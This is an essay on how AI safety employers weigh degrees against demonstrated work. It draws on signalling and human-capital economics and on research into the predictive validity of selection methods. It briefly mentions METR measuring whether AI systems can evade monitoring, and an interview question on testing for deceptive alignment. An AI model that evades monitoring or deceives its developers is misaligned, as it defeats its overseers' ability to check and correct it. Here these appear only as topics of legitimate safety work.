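# Formal credentials and demonstrated work as hiring signals in AI safety

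## Who hires for AI safety work and what employers cannot see

AI safety is the work of understanding and reducing the dangers that advanced artificial intelligence may bring. It includes technical research on AI models and policy work, such as advising governments, drafting rules and checking that companies follow them. Employers in the field rely on two broad kinds of evidence when hiring, credentials and demonstrated work. A credential is a formal qualification from an institution, such as a degree, licence or certificate; a doctorate in machine learning is a common one in this field. Demonstrated work is output an employer can inspect, such as code, a paper, a policy memo or a replication (a repeat of someone else's experiment to check the result). Most employers look at both, but a research team and a ministry weigh them very differently.

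The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The 2025 figures are probably too low, since a commenter thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations, and its author began adding some of them.

### The employers

The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship (a fixed-term, selective training or placement programme) for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found two separate jobs inside these companies. Researchers test new ways of making models safer, and other researchers judge the results. Implementation engineers add the successful ideas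 to the product, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill the engineering jobs mostly with staff who already know their systems, so outsiders have a better chance of getting a research job.

Non-profit groups also do research, and some of them test other organisations' models. METR, for example, measures what AI systems can do without human help and whether they can evade monitoring. AI companies, government bodies and the wider public use its findings, according to its *Careers* page. Non-profits also have to satisfy their funders. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, guesses that well over half of the field's philanthropic money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose grantmakers therefore judge much of the work non-profits do.

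The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best documented of the government institutes. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff study leading models, some of them before release, and advise on how to govern them. Scientists can check the experiments, but officials have to act on the results. In a 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, AISI promises direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. Regulators produce rules and enforcement decisions, which ministers, company lawyers and sometimes courts scrutinise.

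Think tanks and legislative offices write memos, briefings and legislative proposals. Their readers are mostly legislators and officials without technical training. Much of the job is explaining technical matters to them, which is how MATS Research's interviewees described governance work in general. There is little evidence about these employers. MATS Research held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and Zurek found almost nothing public about what policy organisations want from applicants.

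All of these employers need operations staff, who handle contracts, salaries, events and recruitment, and who are judged by the colleagues who depend on them. Zurek distinguishes "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing a research programme. Organisations can hire from any industry for hard ops, but usually want someone who already knows the field for soft ops. Demand for outside checkers is also growing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will have to hire their own staff.

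### The hidden qualities

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence treated hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because an employer does not know how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for some time after the person starts.

AI safety employers have to guess at a candidate's ability, judgement and reliability. Interviewees told MATS Research that the most elusive skill is research taste, which means picking promising questions, cutting a project to a sensible size, and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. They also said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. An afternoon of interviews is therefore unlikely to reveal the difference.

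Hiring the wrong person wastes salary, but the loss of senior researchers' time may matter more. Senior researchers are scarce, and each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. A hire who needs more help than expected takes supervision time from everyone else. MATS Research gives this as the main reason employers have become so picky. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, similarly heard from more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that they wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. At GovAI, a London research organisation on AI governance, a recruiter's mistakes have wider effects because the same team selects both fellows and staff. GovAI warns in its *Hiring Associate* advert that its impact suffers if it fails to spot the best people.

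Employers can also err by turning away someone good, and some openly accept that risk. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), its recruiting lead says the funder would sometimes rather lose a candidate who lacks time for its tests than hire without good information. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* thinks this caution has gone too far, and says many recruiters took on the task out of convenience, have no clear idea of what makes a good candidate, and so fall back on people they already know. It is hard to say who is right, partly because employers notice bad hires but rarely hear what became of the people they rejected.

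### Signals, skill and legibility

Employers cannot see these qualities directly, so they rely on signals. A signal is something visible that indicates ability because less able people find it harder to obtain. A place on a competitive fellowship is an example, since Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Signals can also indicate motivation. BlueDot says employers read its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation, which is plausible because the course mainly requires time, but BlueDot has an obvious interest in saying so.

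Human capital is the skills and knowledge that make people more productive, however they acquired them. For a policy job, it includes knowing which US agency handles what and how Congress differs from the executive branch. MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates lack this knowledge, and that much of it comes only from working in or near government. Someone who learned it as an intern may have no certificate and still be more useful to a think tank than someone who has one. A degree can involve both human capital and signalling, and economists have long argued over how much each contributes to graduates' pay.

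Evidence of ability also varies in legibility, which is how easily an assessor without specialist knowledge can understand and check it. Any personnel officer can understand a law degree and confirm it with the university. But assessing a replication in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires someone who can follow the code and knows the original result.

Technical employers often use the word "signal" more loosely, for evidence they can examine directly. The founder of Apollo Research, an evaluator, uses it this way in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). He imagines two applicants for an interpretability job with the same education and equally good ideas, one of whom has also finished a three-month project and published the code. The employer can judge that applicant's skill from the code, and can infer persistence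 and real interest from the finished project. He thinks those three months make a huge difference, even compared with the roughly five years of education the applicants share. A research lead would see why immediately, but a general recruiter reading the same résumés might not.

### The stages of selection

Most employers go through similar steps: an application screen, some test of work, interviews, reference checks and an offer. OpenAI's *Interview guide*, *Our Hiring Process* from Epoch AI (a non-profit that studies trends in AI) and GovAI's advert for a *Hiring Specialist* show that employers differ in the order of these steps and in how much they ask for.

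| Employer | First screen | Test of work | Interviews and later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Résumé | Paired coding, take-home project or technical test, depending on the team | 4–6 hours with 4–6 people; sometimes references |
| METR | Usually a code screen | Paid take-home test | Technical and behavioural interviews; paid trial of about two days |
| Epoch AI | Anonymised answers, read before any CV | Short task, then a paid 5–10 hour task with anonymous grading | Interview with 1–3 staff, between the two tasks |
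| Coefficient Giving | Résumé, read by a person | Paid test with anonymous grading, perhaps five hours | Interviews, usually after the test |
| AISI, technical posts | CV and short statement | One or two assessments | 2–4 interviews, one with leadership |
| AISI, other posts | CV | Sometimes a presentation or take-home task | 2–4 interviews, one with leadership |
| GovAI, operations post | Written application | Paid remote test | Interview and references |

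Credentials are most likely to be useful at the initial screen, where reviewers have little time. AI safety employers seldom publish figures on this, but a charity outside the field has published a fuller record. *From job posting to hire* describes the 2026 hiring round at Mieux Donner, a French charity that raises money for other charities. It received 424 applications and spent about five minutes screening each. The reviewer used biography as a rough guide, mostly checking whether the applicant had ever got into a competitive university or job. Of the 189 people who passed the screen, 163 went on to a long practical task, 27 passed it, and three were hired. Scores on the written application had almost no relation to scores on the task. This is discouraging for employers who screen on paper, although part of the weak relation arises because the weakest applicants never took the task, and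 a narrower range of scores makes any relation harder to detect.

Neel Nanda, who selects fellows for the MATS programme, has the same worry about AI safety. Commenting on the Apollo founder's essay, he called CV screening very noisy and said it is easy to favour credentials too much. He learns far more from the ten-hour task his own applicants do, and he accepts many who look mediocre on paper and rejects some who look strong. The essay had said that applicants rejected at the CV stage "clearly aren't" ready, which the founder changed to "might not be" after Nanda's comment. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, a later call for applicants, lists professors and undergraduates new to the subject among his past fellows.

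Employers have tried to make their screening less crude. Epoch AI hides CVs until the first cut is over. Coefficient Giving has a person read every application, so that nobody is rejected for lacking a keyword. Britain's AISI may use AI tools to summarise applications and help rank them against the published criteria, but its *Expression of Interest* advert says that people make every decision. OpenAI describes itself as not credential-driven, probably sincerely, but its recruiters also begin with a résumé.

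The next stage is the work test, in which the employer sets and marks a task resembling the job. Several employers grade these tests without knowing who wrote them, so a degree can count for nothing at this stage. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal. Applicants had to identify a gap in current research, say how they would study it, and explain how they would get the findings to the people who need them. Draganov, who led the hiring, thought the test and references together would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process did, and he used interviews mainly to check fit. This is one manager's impression of a team he had just picked. The test alone cost around $10,000, and at Coefficient Giving,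 grading one round can take a week.

Other employers expect more from interviews. The Apollo founder conducted 70 to 100 of them in a year and was surprised at how much he could learn in so little time. He doubted that anyone could fake being a good machine-learning engineer for an hour. Yong and Joseph write in *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* that interviewers may ask a candidate to design a test for deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The question may have no right answer, and the interviewer watches how the candidate breaks the problem down and what they admit to not knowing. Demonstrated work also matters in these interviews, because candidates have to explain and criticise their own projects, including what they would now do differently.

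Reference checks usually come late. MATS asks applicants for two referees at the start but contacts them only for some of those who pass the first stage. The timing is a poor guide to how much references matter. MATS Research's interviewees rated a calibrated reference, meaning a judgement from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows, above credentials, interviews and even publications. They rated ordinary academic letters poorly by comparison, and one complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant.

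Before making an offer, an employer must also check that it is allowed to hire the person. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but other staff must meet civil service nationality rules, and some posts need a security clearance that usually depends on years of residence in Britain. Some government jobs have an education requirement, which excludes anyone without a stated degree or coursework, whatever their experience. An applicant who fails such a rule cannot be hired, however well they do on a work test.

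The same item can serve as different evidence at each stage of hiring. A PhD, for example, is a credential, a period of training and a body of work. A reviewer with five minutes sees the credential, an anonymous grader sees only whatever skill the training produced, and an interviewer who asks about the thesis is examining demonstrated work. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* says that about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, while others never went to college, and it tells applicants to put independent research, blog posts and open-source code at the top of the résumé. The share of staff with PhDs does not show whether Anthropic hired them for the degree, for what they learned while earning it, or for the papers they wrote.

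## How a degree raises pay by building skill or revealing ability

The question about Anthropic's PhDs is part of a wider dispute among economists about why graduates earn more. According to the human-capital account, education makes people more productive, and employers pay for the extra output. According to the signalling account, education helps employers identify people who were already more productive. A degree is useful to employers under either account, but the accounts differ on what could replace it. If a degree only reveals ability, a cheaper test might reveal the same thing, but if it builds skill, a candidate without one must have learned the skill elsewhere.

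### Education as an investment

The human-capital account owes much to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1962 article *Investment in Human Capital* considers anything that raises people's future income by building resources into them, including medical care and vitamins as well as schooling. Much of the article concerns training at work. Some of this training is useful to many employers, as when a machinist learns his trade in the army and can then work for a steel or aircraft firm. Rival firms bid for that skill, so the machinist's wage rises by as much as his output, and whoever trained him earns no return. Becker concluded that firms provide such general training only if the trainees pay for it by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere while they learn.

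Mincer (1974), in *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power*, turned the idea into an equation. His simplest version assumes that studying costs nothing except time, and that someone who studies for s years then works for n years at constant pay Y(s). Money that arrives later is worth less, at a discount rate r. Valued from the day the studying starts, lifetime earnings are

V(s) = Y(s) × e^(−rs) × (1 − e^(−rn)) / r

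The same formula with s = 0 covers someone who starts work at once. People will put up with the delay only if higher pay makes up for it, so Mincer sets the two values equal. Most of the formula cancels, leaving Y(s) = Y(0) × e^(rs), or in logarithms

ln Y(s) = ln Y(0) + rs

Each extra year of study therefore raises pay by the same percentage. At a discount rate of 10%, four years of study have to raise pay by about 49%.

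Mincer then extended the equation to cover what people learn at work. In *Summary and Agenda* (1974), the closing chapter of the same book, he found that years of schooling alone explained less than a tenth of the variation in American men's pay. The share was about a third among men in the first decade of their careers, before differences in later training had much effect.

The schooling equation does not depend on what students learn. Students would need the same extra pay to make up for four years spent reading Latin verse, and an employer who required that study, for any reason, would have to offer that extra pay. Pay data can therefore fit the equation perfectly even if school builds no useful skill.

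### Spence's example

Spence showed how education could raise pay without teaching anything. He called attributes that applicants can acquire, such as education, "signals", and fixed attributes, such as age or sex, "indices". Acquiring a signal can take money, time and misery, and this burden has to be lighter for better applicants. If it were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about the signal, and employers would learn nothing from it.

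Suppose an employer is hiring from two groups of workers but cannot tell them apart. Less able workers each produce 1, and more able workers each produce 2. Workers can buy education, which does not affect what they produce. An amount y of education costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2.

The employer starts by guessing that people with at least a threshold amount of education, T, are more able than everyone else, and so offers them a wage of 2 and everyone else a wage of 1. Nobody has a reason to get any amount of education other than zero or exactly T, because the wage rises only at T.

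A less able worker can have 1 without education or 2 − T with it, and goes without when

1 > 2 − T, which means T > 1.

An abler worker can have 1 without education or 2 − T/2 with it, and buys it when

2 − T/2 > 1, which means T < 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The employer hires, sees that the educated workers do produce 2 and the others 1, and has no reason to change the rule. With a threshold of 1.5, the choices look like this:

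| Worker | Output | Pay without education | Pay minus cost with 1.5 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | No education |
| Abler | 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1.5 units |

The more able workers end up with 1.25, but they might do better if nobody could signal, because the employer would then pay everyone the average output. If a share q of the workforce is less able, that average is q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − q. This is more than 1.25 whenever q is below 0.75, meaning that the more able make up over a quarter of the workforce. With equal numbers of each, everyone would earn 1.5, so even the more able workers would gain 0.25. A more able worker can't get this result alone, though, because anyone who skips education is paid 1.

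When abler workers make up less than a quarter of the total, the comparison reverses, because they gain a lot by standing out from a weak pool. AI safety hiring may sometimes resemble this case. If few applicants for a research job can do the work, the strong ones have reason to welcome a demanding selection process, even if it takes a lot of their time.

The threshold in the example can also vary. A threshold of 1.1 sorts workers as well as one of 1.9, but abler workers keep 1.45 under the lower threshold and 1.05 under the higher. Spence used these two thresholds to show how equally able men and women could face different requirements. Employers who judge each sex by its own past record may require 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women indefinitely, because their experience will seem to confirm both rules.

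An education requirement can persist even when it doesn't separate more able workers from less able ones. Suppose employers believe that anyone below the threshold is less able, and treat everyone above it as a random draw from the workforce, worth 2 − q. If the threshold is below 1 − q, both groups get the education because the extra pay more than makes up for it. When the groups are equal in size, this happens at any threshold below 0.5. Everyone then has the qualification, so it carries no information about ability, and employers never test their belief by hiring someone without it. An organisation that rejects every applicant without a degree similarly never finds out how those applicants would have performed.

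Spence's example assumed that education doesn't make workers more productive, to isolate its effect as a signal. He accepted that education could also raise productivity, but if it did so enough for everyone to want a lot of it, it might stop working as a signal.

### The value of finishing

In Spence's hypothetical example, educated workers earn twice as much as the rest and also produce twice as much, which is the same pattern that useful schooling would create. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange note that, in general, both accounts explain the link between education and earnings. More able people may also stay in school longer, and they might earn more even if employers ignored degrees. A wage premium for graduates therefore can't show which account is right, so economists have had to look for situations in which they can separate education's effect on skill from its value as a signal.

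One approach compares the pay of people who spent equally long in education but did not all finish a degree. Economists call the extra pay for finishing a "sheepskin effect", after the material of old diplomas. Earlier researchers usually knew only how many years people had studied, so they had to assume that sixteen years meant a bachelor's degree. Jaeger and Page (1996), in *Degrees Matter*, avoided this assumption by matching the same people's answers to the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, in March 1991 and March 1992. The survey's education question changed between those dates from years completed to degrees received, so the researchers knew both for each person.

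The main estimates come from Jaeger's *Essays in Empirical Labor Economics* (1995), which used a sample of about 18,700 workers aged 25 to 64. Finishing high school raised pay by an estimated 10.6% on top of the effect of the years spent there, compared with 3.4% under an older method. Finishing a bachelor's degree raised it by 27.3%, compared with 11.4% under the older method. The diploma accounted for more than half of the extra pay associated with four years of college.

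The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote *The Case Against Education*, relies on this pattern in arguing that education is mostly signalling. In a rough check for Econlib (2013) using the General Social Survey, another American survey, he found that each year of education went with 11.3% higher earnings, but only 2.4% once he took degrees into account. On those numbers, four years of college without a degree would add only about a tenth to someone's pay. The last few months of a course are unlikely to teach so much more than all the months before them, so employers seem to be rewarding finishing itself. On his blog, Bet On It, Caplan says they do so because finishing is a sign of determination and ambition. He accepts that sheepskin effects could in principle reflect skill, but says most researchers attribute them to signalling.

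People who drop out near the end of a degree may differ from those who finish in ways that employers can see but surveys don't record. Some will have failed courses, for example. If so, part of the pay premium for finishing comes from these differences, and the diploma itself raises pay by less than it appears to.

Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, separated the diploma's value as a signal from the value of the schooling and ability behind it. In Florida and Texas, students who completed the final year of high school still had to pass an exit exam to get a diploma. Students just above and just below the pass mark had much the same schooling and ability, but those above were far more likely to get the diploma. If employers valued the diploma as a signal, pay should jump at the pass mark. Clark and Martorell found little sign of this. In a 2010 working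 paper of the same name, Martorell and Clark combined the two states and could rule out an effect on pay larger than 5% or 6%, whereas ordinary comparisons of workers with and without diplomas had suggested 10% to 20%.

Caplan himself admired the data and thought they allowed the strongest test yet. But the study cannot exclude a signal worth 4% or 5% of pay, which would still be valuable. Its subjects were also unusual because they had failed the exam at least once and were still taking it at the end of high school. Employers may seldom check whether such applicants have a diploma, and may learn more from talking to them. A doctorate is easier to verify and takes much longer to get. The study also did not test whether employers treat staying in school to the end as a signal, because students on both sides of the pass mark had done that.

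### What employers learn later

Another approach follows workers after they start work. If employers use education as a stand-in for ability, pay should depend less on education as they see more of each person's work. Altonji and Pierret (2001) tested this in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, using data on young men from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which in 1979 began following Americans born between 1957 and 1964.

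The researchers needed a measure of ability that they could see but employers could not. They used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the survey's participants had taken, and also tried fathers' education and older siblings' wages. As the men gained experience, their pay followed these measures more closely and their schooling less closely. Employers had evidently been using education to guess at ability, as Spence supposed.

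The same finding limits how much a signal can be worth. A student pays for it with years of study, and benefits only until employers find out the truth. In a simple version of the model, the return to a year of school after t years of work is

return = skill effect + w(t) × signal effect

where w(t) starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as employers see more of the person's work. If it shrinks quickly, the signal earns little over a career, and students must be getting most of their return from skill. Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that employers' initial errors halve within three years.

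Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, repeated the estimate with more years of data. At the start of a career, an extra year of school was associated with roughly 11% higher pay, while a higher test score was associated with no increase. Later, the return to a year of school fell towards half that, and a test score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16% higher pay. Employers' errors in judging workers shrank by a quarter after one year of work, by half after three and by three-quarters after nine. But employers learned more slowly about Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Ablay and Lange estimated that errors about this group took about eight years to halve using test scores, and about fifteen using schooling. Slower learning leaves more room for signalling, but they still attribute at most 25% of the return to education to signalling,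 and they call the evidence thin.

Critics of the signalling view were citing evidence that employers quickly learn how able their workers are well before Caplan's book appeared. *Education isn't mainly about signalling* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this finding devastating and asks why anyone would need years of school to show what an employer can often see within months. The writer thinks that school mainly instils productive habits, which is why it so often does not feel like learning. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a degree must be a signal because its syllabus is useless. However, "months" is an exaggeration, since on Lange's figures half of employers' initial error in judging ability remains after three years.

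The model assumes that employers share what they learn about a worker and that competition keeps pay in line with it, which Ablay and Lange admit is a strong assumption. It also doesn't cover people who never get the job, which limits what it can explain about hiring. If every recruiter rejects a candidate for lacking a degree, that candidate has no chance to change their minds, however quickly employers learn about the people they hire.

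Aryal and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately, using compulsory schooling laws in Norway. If a law made everyone in one town stay in school for an extra year, employers who knew about the law would have no reason to think that people from the town were more able than before, so they would pay them more only for what they had learned. Employers who didn't know about it would treat the extra year as the usual sign of ability and pay for that as well. The difference between the two pay rises is the value of the signal.

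The researchers could study a version of both situations because the laws differed between central and non-central municipalities. They estimated that a year of schooling raised pay by 7.9%, with 70% of the increase (about 5.5 percentage points) due to productivity and 30% (about 2.4 points) due to signalling.

These results make it hard to accept that ordinary schooling is mostly signalling. They are not fully independent, because Lange co-wrote the 2007 estimate, the later review and the Norwegian study. The Norwegian reforms affected compulsory schooling, where teenagers may still be learning skills every employer needs. Caplan's case is stronger for degrees, since the premium for completing a bachelor's degree is large and results from an exam for American high-school students do little to explain it away.

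### A doctorate and a replication

These studies cover American workers and school leavers, and Norwegian men, but none samples AI researchers specifically. They also measure pay, which is only a rough guide to how well someone does a job. Jaeger and Page's estimate for doctorates is the closest evidence. White men with a doctorate earned 9% more than white men who had studied for as long but held only a bachelor's degree, and the gap for white women was 11%. The margins of error are so wide that both true figures could be zero. The estimates also combine all subjects and date from the early 1990s, so they are of little use for judging a PhD in machine learning today. Applying the theories to AI safety therefore means reasoning from the mechanisms they propose.

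A machine-learning PhD can build skill. Students spend years choosing questions, running experiments that fail and defending their results to experts, which probably makes them better researchers. The training is general in Becker's sense, because many employers can use it. Becker argued that workers pay for general training themselves, and PhD students pay for much of theirs by living on a stipend when a company might offer a good salary. By Mincer's formula, with a discount rate of 10%, five years without income would have to raise later pay by about 65% to make up for the lost earnings, though a stipend lowers that figure.

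A PhD can also reveal ability if strong researchers find it easier to complete than weak ones, which seems likely. But much of the cost is the salary the student gives up, which is highest for people whom companies already want. A brilliant engineer with an offer from an AI company may find a doctorate more expensive than a mediocre engineer would, whereas signalling requires it to cost the abler person less. Spence noted that the same attribute can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may fall with one kind of ability and not with another. A PhD could therefore be decent evidence of research ability but poor evidence of engineering ability. This might be one reason some of Anthropic's technical staff never went to college, though there are many other possible reasons.

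Spence also considered education that comes only in large pieces. If workers in his example could buy one unit or three, but nothing in between, one unit would not deter the less able, and three would cost abler workers 1.5 for a pay rise of 1. Signalling would fail even though abler workers still had lower costs. Someone choosing between BlueDot's 30-hour course and a five-year doctorate faces a similar problem. A replication that takes a few months is one way to fill the gap, and it may deter people who are not very good or not very interested.

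Replicating a published result on one's own builds skill too. The candidate has to write and debug the code, and may discover that the result depends on choices the original paper never mentions. They probably learn less than they would with a supervisor, because there may be nobody to point out their mistakes. The finished work signals ability if weaker candidates would have taken much longer or given up, but AI coding tools may make this less likely. A candidate with savings can also take three months off to do a replication, while an equally able one with a family to support may not be able to. Spence expected signaling costs to differ for reasons unrelated to ability, and said this would keep employers from sorting people perfectly.

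In Spence's example, employers see how much education candidates have but none of their work before hiring them. A replication has the advantage of showing employers some work in advance, giving them a little of the evidence that normally builds up over the first years of a job. One project is limited evidence, and the candidate chose which one to show. Even so, an employer who has read good code should rely less on a degree to judge ability, just as employers in the learning studies relied less on schooling once they had seen people work. A recruiter who cannot read the code knows only that the candidate went to some trouble, which is roughly what Spence's employers know about a candidate's education.

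Credentials and demonstrated work also differ in what they show when a candidate does not finish. A student who leaves a PhD six months early may have nearly all the skill of a graduate but no credential. An unfinished replication, with clear code and an honest account of where it went wrong, may still show most of what the candidate can do. An AI company could look for a sheepskin effect in its own hiring by comparing how often it interviews applicants who finished their doctorates and applicants with similar publications who left near the end. If it interviewed a much larger share of those who finished, it would be giving weight to completion itself, which might be sensible if persistence matters in the job.

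## How well degrees and work tests predict job performance

Psychologists who study hiring try to measure job performance directly rather than infer it from pay. They test applicants, then compare the scores of those hired with how well they perform once they have settled into the job. The correlation between scores and performance is the test's predictive validity. A test with a validity of 0 is no better than choosing at random, and one with a validity of 1 would rank future employees perfectly, but real tests rarely get much above 0.5.

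These studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and supervisors often disagree about the same person. This noise makes every test look less predictive than it is, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a measure of how consistent the ratings are. With a typical reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25/√0.60, or about 0.32.

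### The 1998 estimates and the revision

A typical study covers only 40 to 70 employees, so chance can make the same test look good at one firm and useless at another. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) addresses this by pooling 85 years of studies on 19 selection methods. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, had the highest validity, at 0.54. Years of education scored 0.10, not far above handwriting analysis at 0.02.

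Employers and researchers relied on these figures for more than two decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three co-authors recalculated many of them, and most came out lower. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The last column of the table below shows the validity that about nine settings in ten should exceed.

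| Evidence | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | no new estimate | no new estimate |

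In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer. Structured interviews have the highest average validity in the revised list, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Work samples have a lower average, but the low end of their range is slightly higher, so an employer unsure of its interviewers might reasonably prefer them. Most employers combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of up to five common methods and found an average validity of 0.47, compared with 0.51 using the older figures.

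Schmidt and Hunter also compared two ways of scoring an applicant's history. In the point method, common in American government hiring, applicants earn points for each year of schooling or experience and for each course, regardless of how well they did. Its validity was 0.11. In the behavioural consistency method, applicants describe past achievements relevant to the job, and assessors score them against examples of stronger and weaker ones. Its validity was 0.45. That figure may be too high, given how far other estimates from 1998 have fallen, and a good scoring scale takes a lot of work to build. The gap is still large, and it favours examining applicants' work over counting their qualifications.

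### Why the estimates fell

Much of the revision turns on a problem called range restriction. An employer can only rate the people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, the low scorers who might have done badly are missing from the data, and the test looks less useful than it was. For a test that correlates r with performance among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is roughly

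r(hired) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores among the people hired divided by the spread among all applicants. If r is 0.5 and hiring cuts the spread in half, the employer will see a correlation of only 0.28. Researchers run the formula backwards to recover the original figure.

To do this they need to know u, which they can usually find only in studies that test applicants and then follow those who are hired. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses test current employees, who were hired by some other means, so their scores on a new test should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do. Earlier meta-analyses applied the large correction that suits studies of applicants to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues made no correction unless they had a sound basis for estimating one.

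But overcorrection can't explain the fall for work samples or job-knowledge tests, because Schmidt and Hunter had no data to correct those figures for range restriction. Newer studies are the likelier reason, and they have also lowered the estimate for cognitive tests again. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23. The paper suggests this is because manufacturing jobs have become less common and employers now count teamwork as part of performance.

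One objection to the revision is that cognitive tests show similar correlations with job performance among applicants and existing staff, which suggests that range restriction affects both groups about equally. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, reply that this comparison combines employers who used the test to hire with employers who didn't. An older review that separated them found an average correlation of 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 among applicants when the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 among applicants when the employer used it. The pattern fits their argument, although the differences are small.

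The critics also cite direct evidence on the spread of scores from an older set of US Employment Service studies. The spread among employees within a job was only about two-thirds of the spread among workers in general, which would justify a big correction. Sackett and colleagues reply that in a newer set, covering about 38,000 people, the estimated spread among applicants was only 6% wider than among employees. For the older set, they put u at 0.86 after a reanalysis and an adjustment. By the formula above, that would raise a validity of 0.31 only to about 0.35, compared with the original 0.51.

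In 2024 another group, led by Philip Bobko, objected that the revised list compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones, and traits with methods. This is a fair worry, since cognitive ability is a trait, while an interview is a method that might measure knowledge, ability or charm, depending on the questions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) dispute both points in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. Several of the earlier critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that existing tests already account for most of the variation in performance ratings that hiring could predict.

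The fiercest dispute concerns cognitive tests, so it matters fairly little to someone choosing between a degree and a work test. Work samples predict job performance more than five times as well as years of education on the old figures, and more than three times as well on the new ones. A bigger caveat is that years of education is a crude measure. It treats a doctorate in machine learning the same as one in medieval history, which a research team would not do.

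### A worked example

Schmidt and Hunter give a simple formula for what a hiring method is worth compared with picking at random:

gain per hire = validity × average score of those hired × spread of performance

If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top tenth of applicants, those hired score on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. Their expected job performance is therefore about 1.75 times the validity, also in standard deviations.

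To estimate the effect of this on output, the employer needs to know how much output varies between workers. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the standard deviation of output is 19% of the average in unskilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional jobs. The table uses the 48% figure.

| Result of hiring the top tenth | Validity 0.10 | Validity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Average hire compared with average applicant | +0.18 standard deviations | +0.58 standard deviations |
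| Chance that a hire beats the average applicant | 57% | 73% |
| Extra output in a professional job | 8% | 28% |

An applicant chosen at random has a 50% chance of beating the average applicant, and selecting on a measure with a validity of 0.10 improves that chance only a little. Even with the better method, more than a quarter of the people picked would do worse than the average applicant. Its advantage also depends on having plenty of applicants. For an employer that has to hire half of them, the multiplier on validity is only 0.80 instead of 1.75.

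Schmidt and Hunter also express the spread in job performance in money, as at least 40% of salary. In a job that pays $100,000, moving from a validity of 0.10 to 0.33 would then be worth at least $16,000 per hire per year. That is more than Arcadia Impact paid in total to the 50 people who took its research-proposal test, though that total excludes staff time spent on marking.

### When almost every applicant has a degree

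Schmidt and Hunter explain that the figure of 0.10 for education applies among people who want the same job. Applicants for a typical semi-skilled job might have between 9 and 12 years of schooling, and those with 12 do only slightly better than those with 9. But in the population as a whole, education correlates at about 0.55 with cognitive ability, and it strongly affects which jobs people can get.

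Range restriction is probably extreme in AI safety research. Suppose that technical education had a correlation of 0.5 with research performance among everyone who might conceivably do the work. If the people who actually apply vary only a fifth as much in their education, the formula for range restriction gives a correlation of 0.11 among them. Degrees would then be almost no help to a hiring manager in choosing among her applicants. The correlation would be low because people without training in mathematics and programming seldom apply, not because the training is useless. If she advertised to a much wider group, education might predict performance better.

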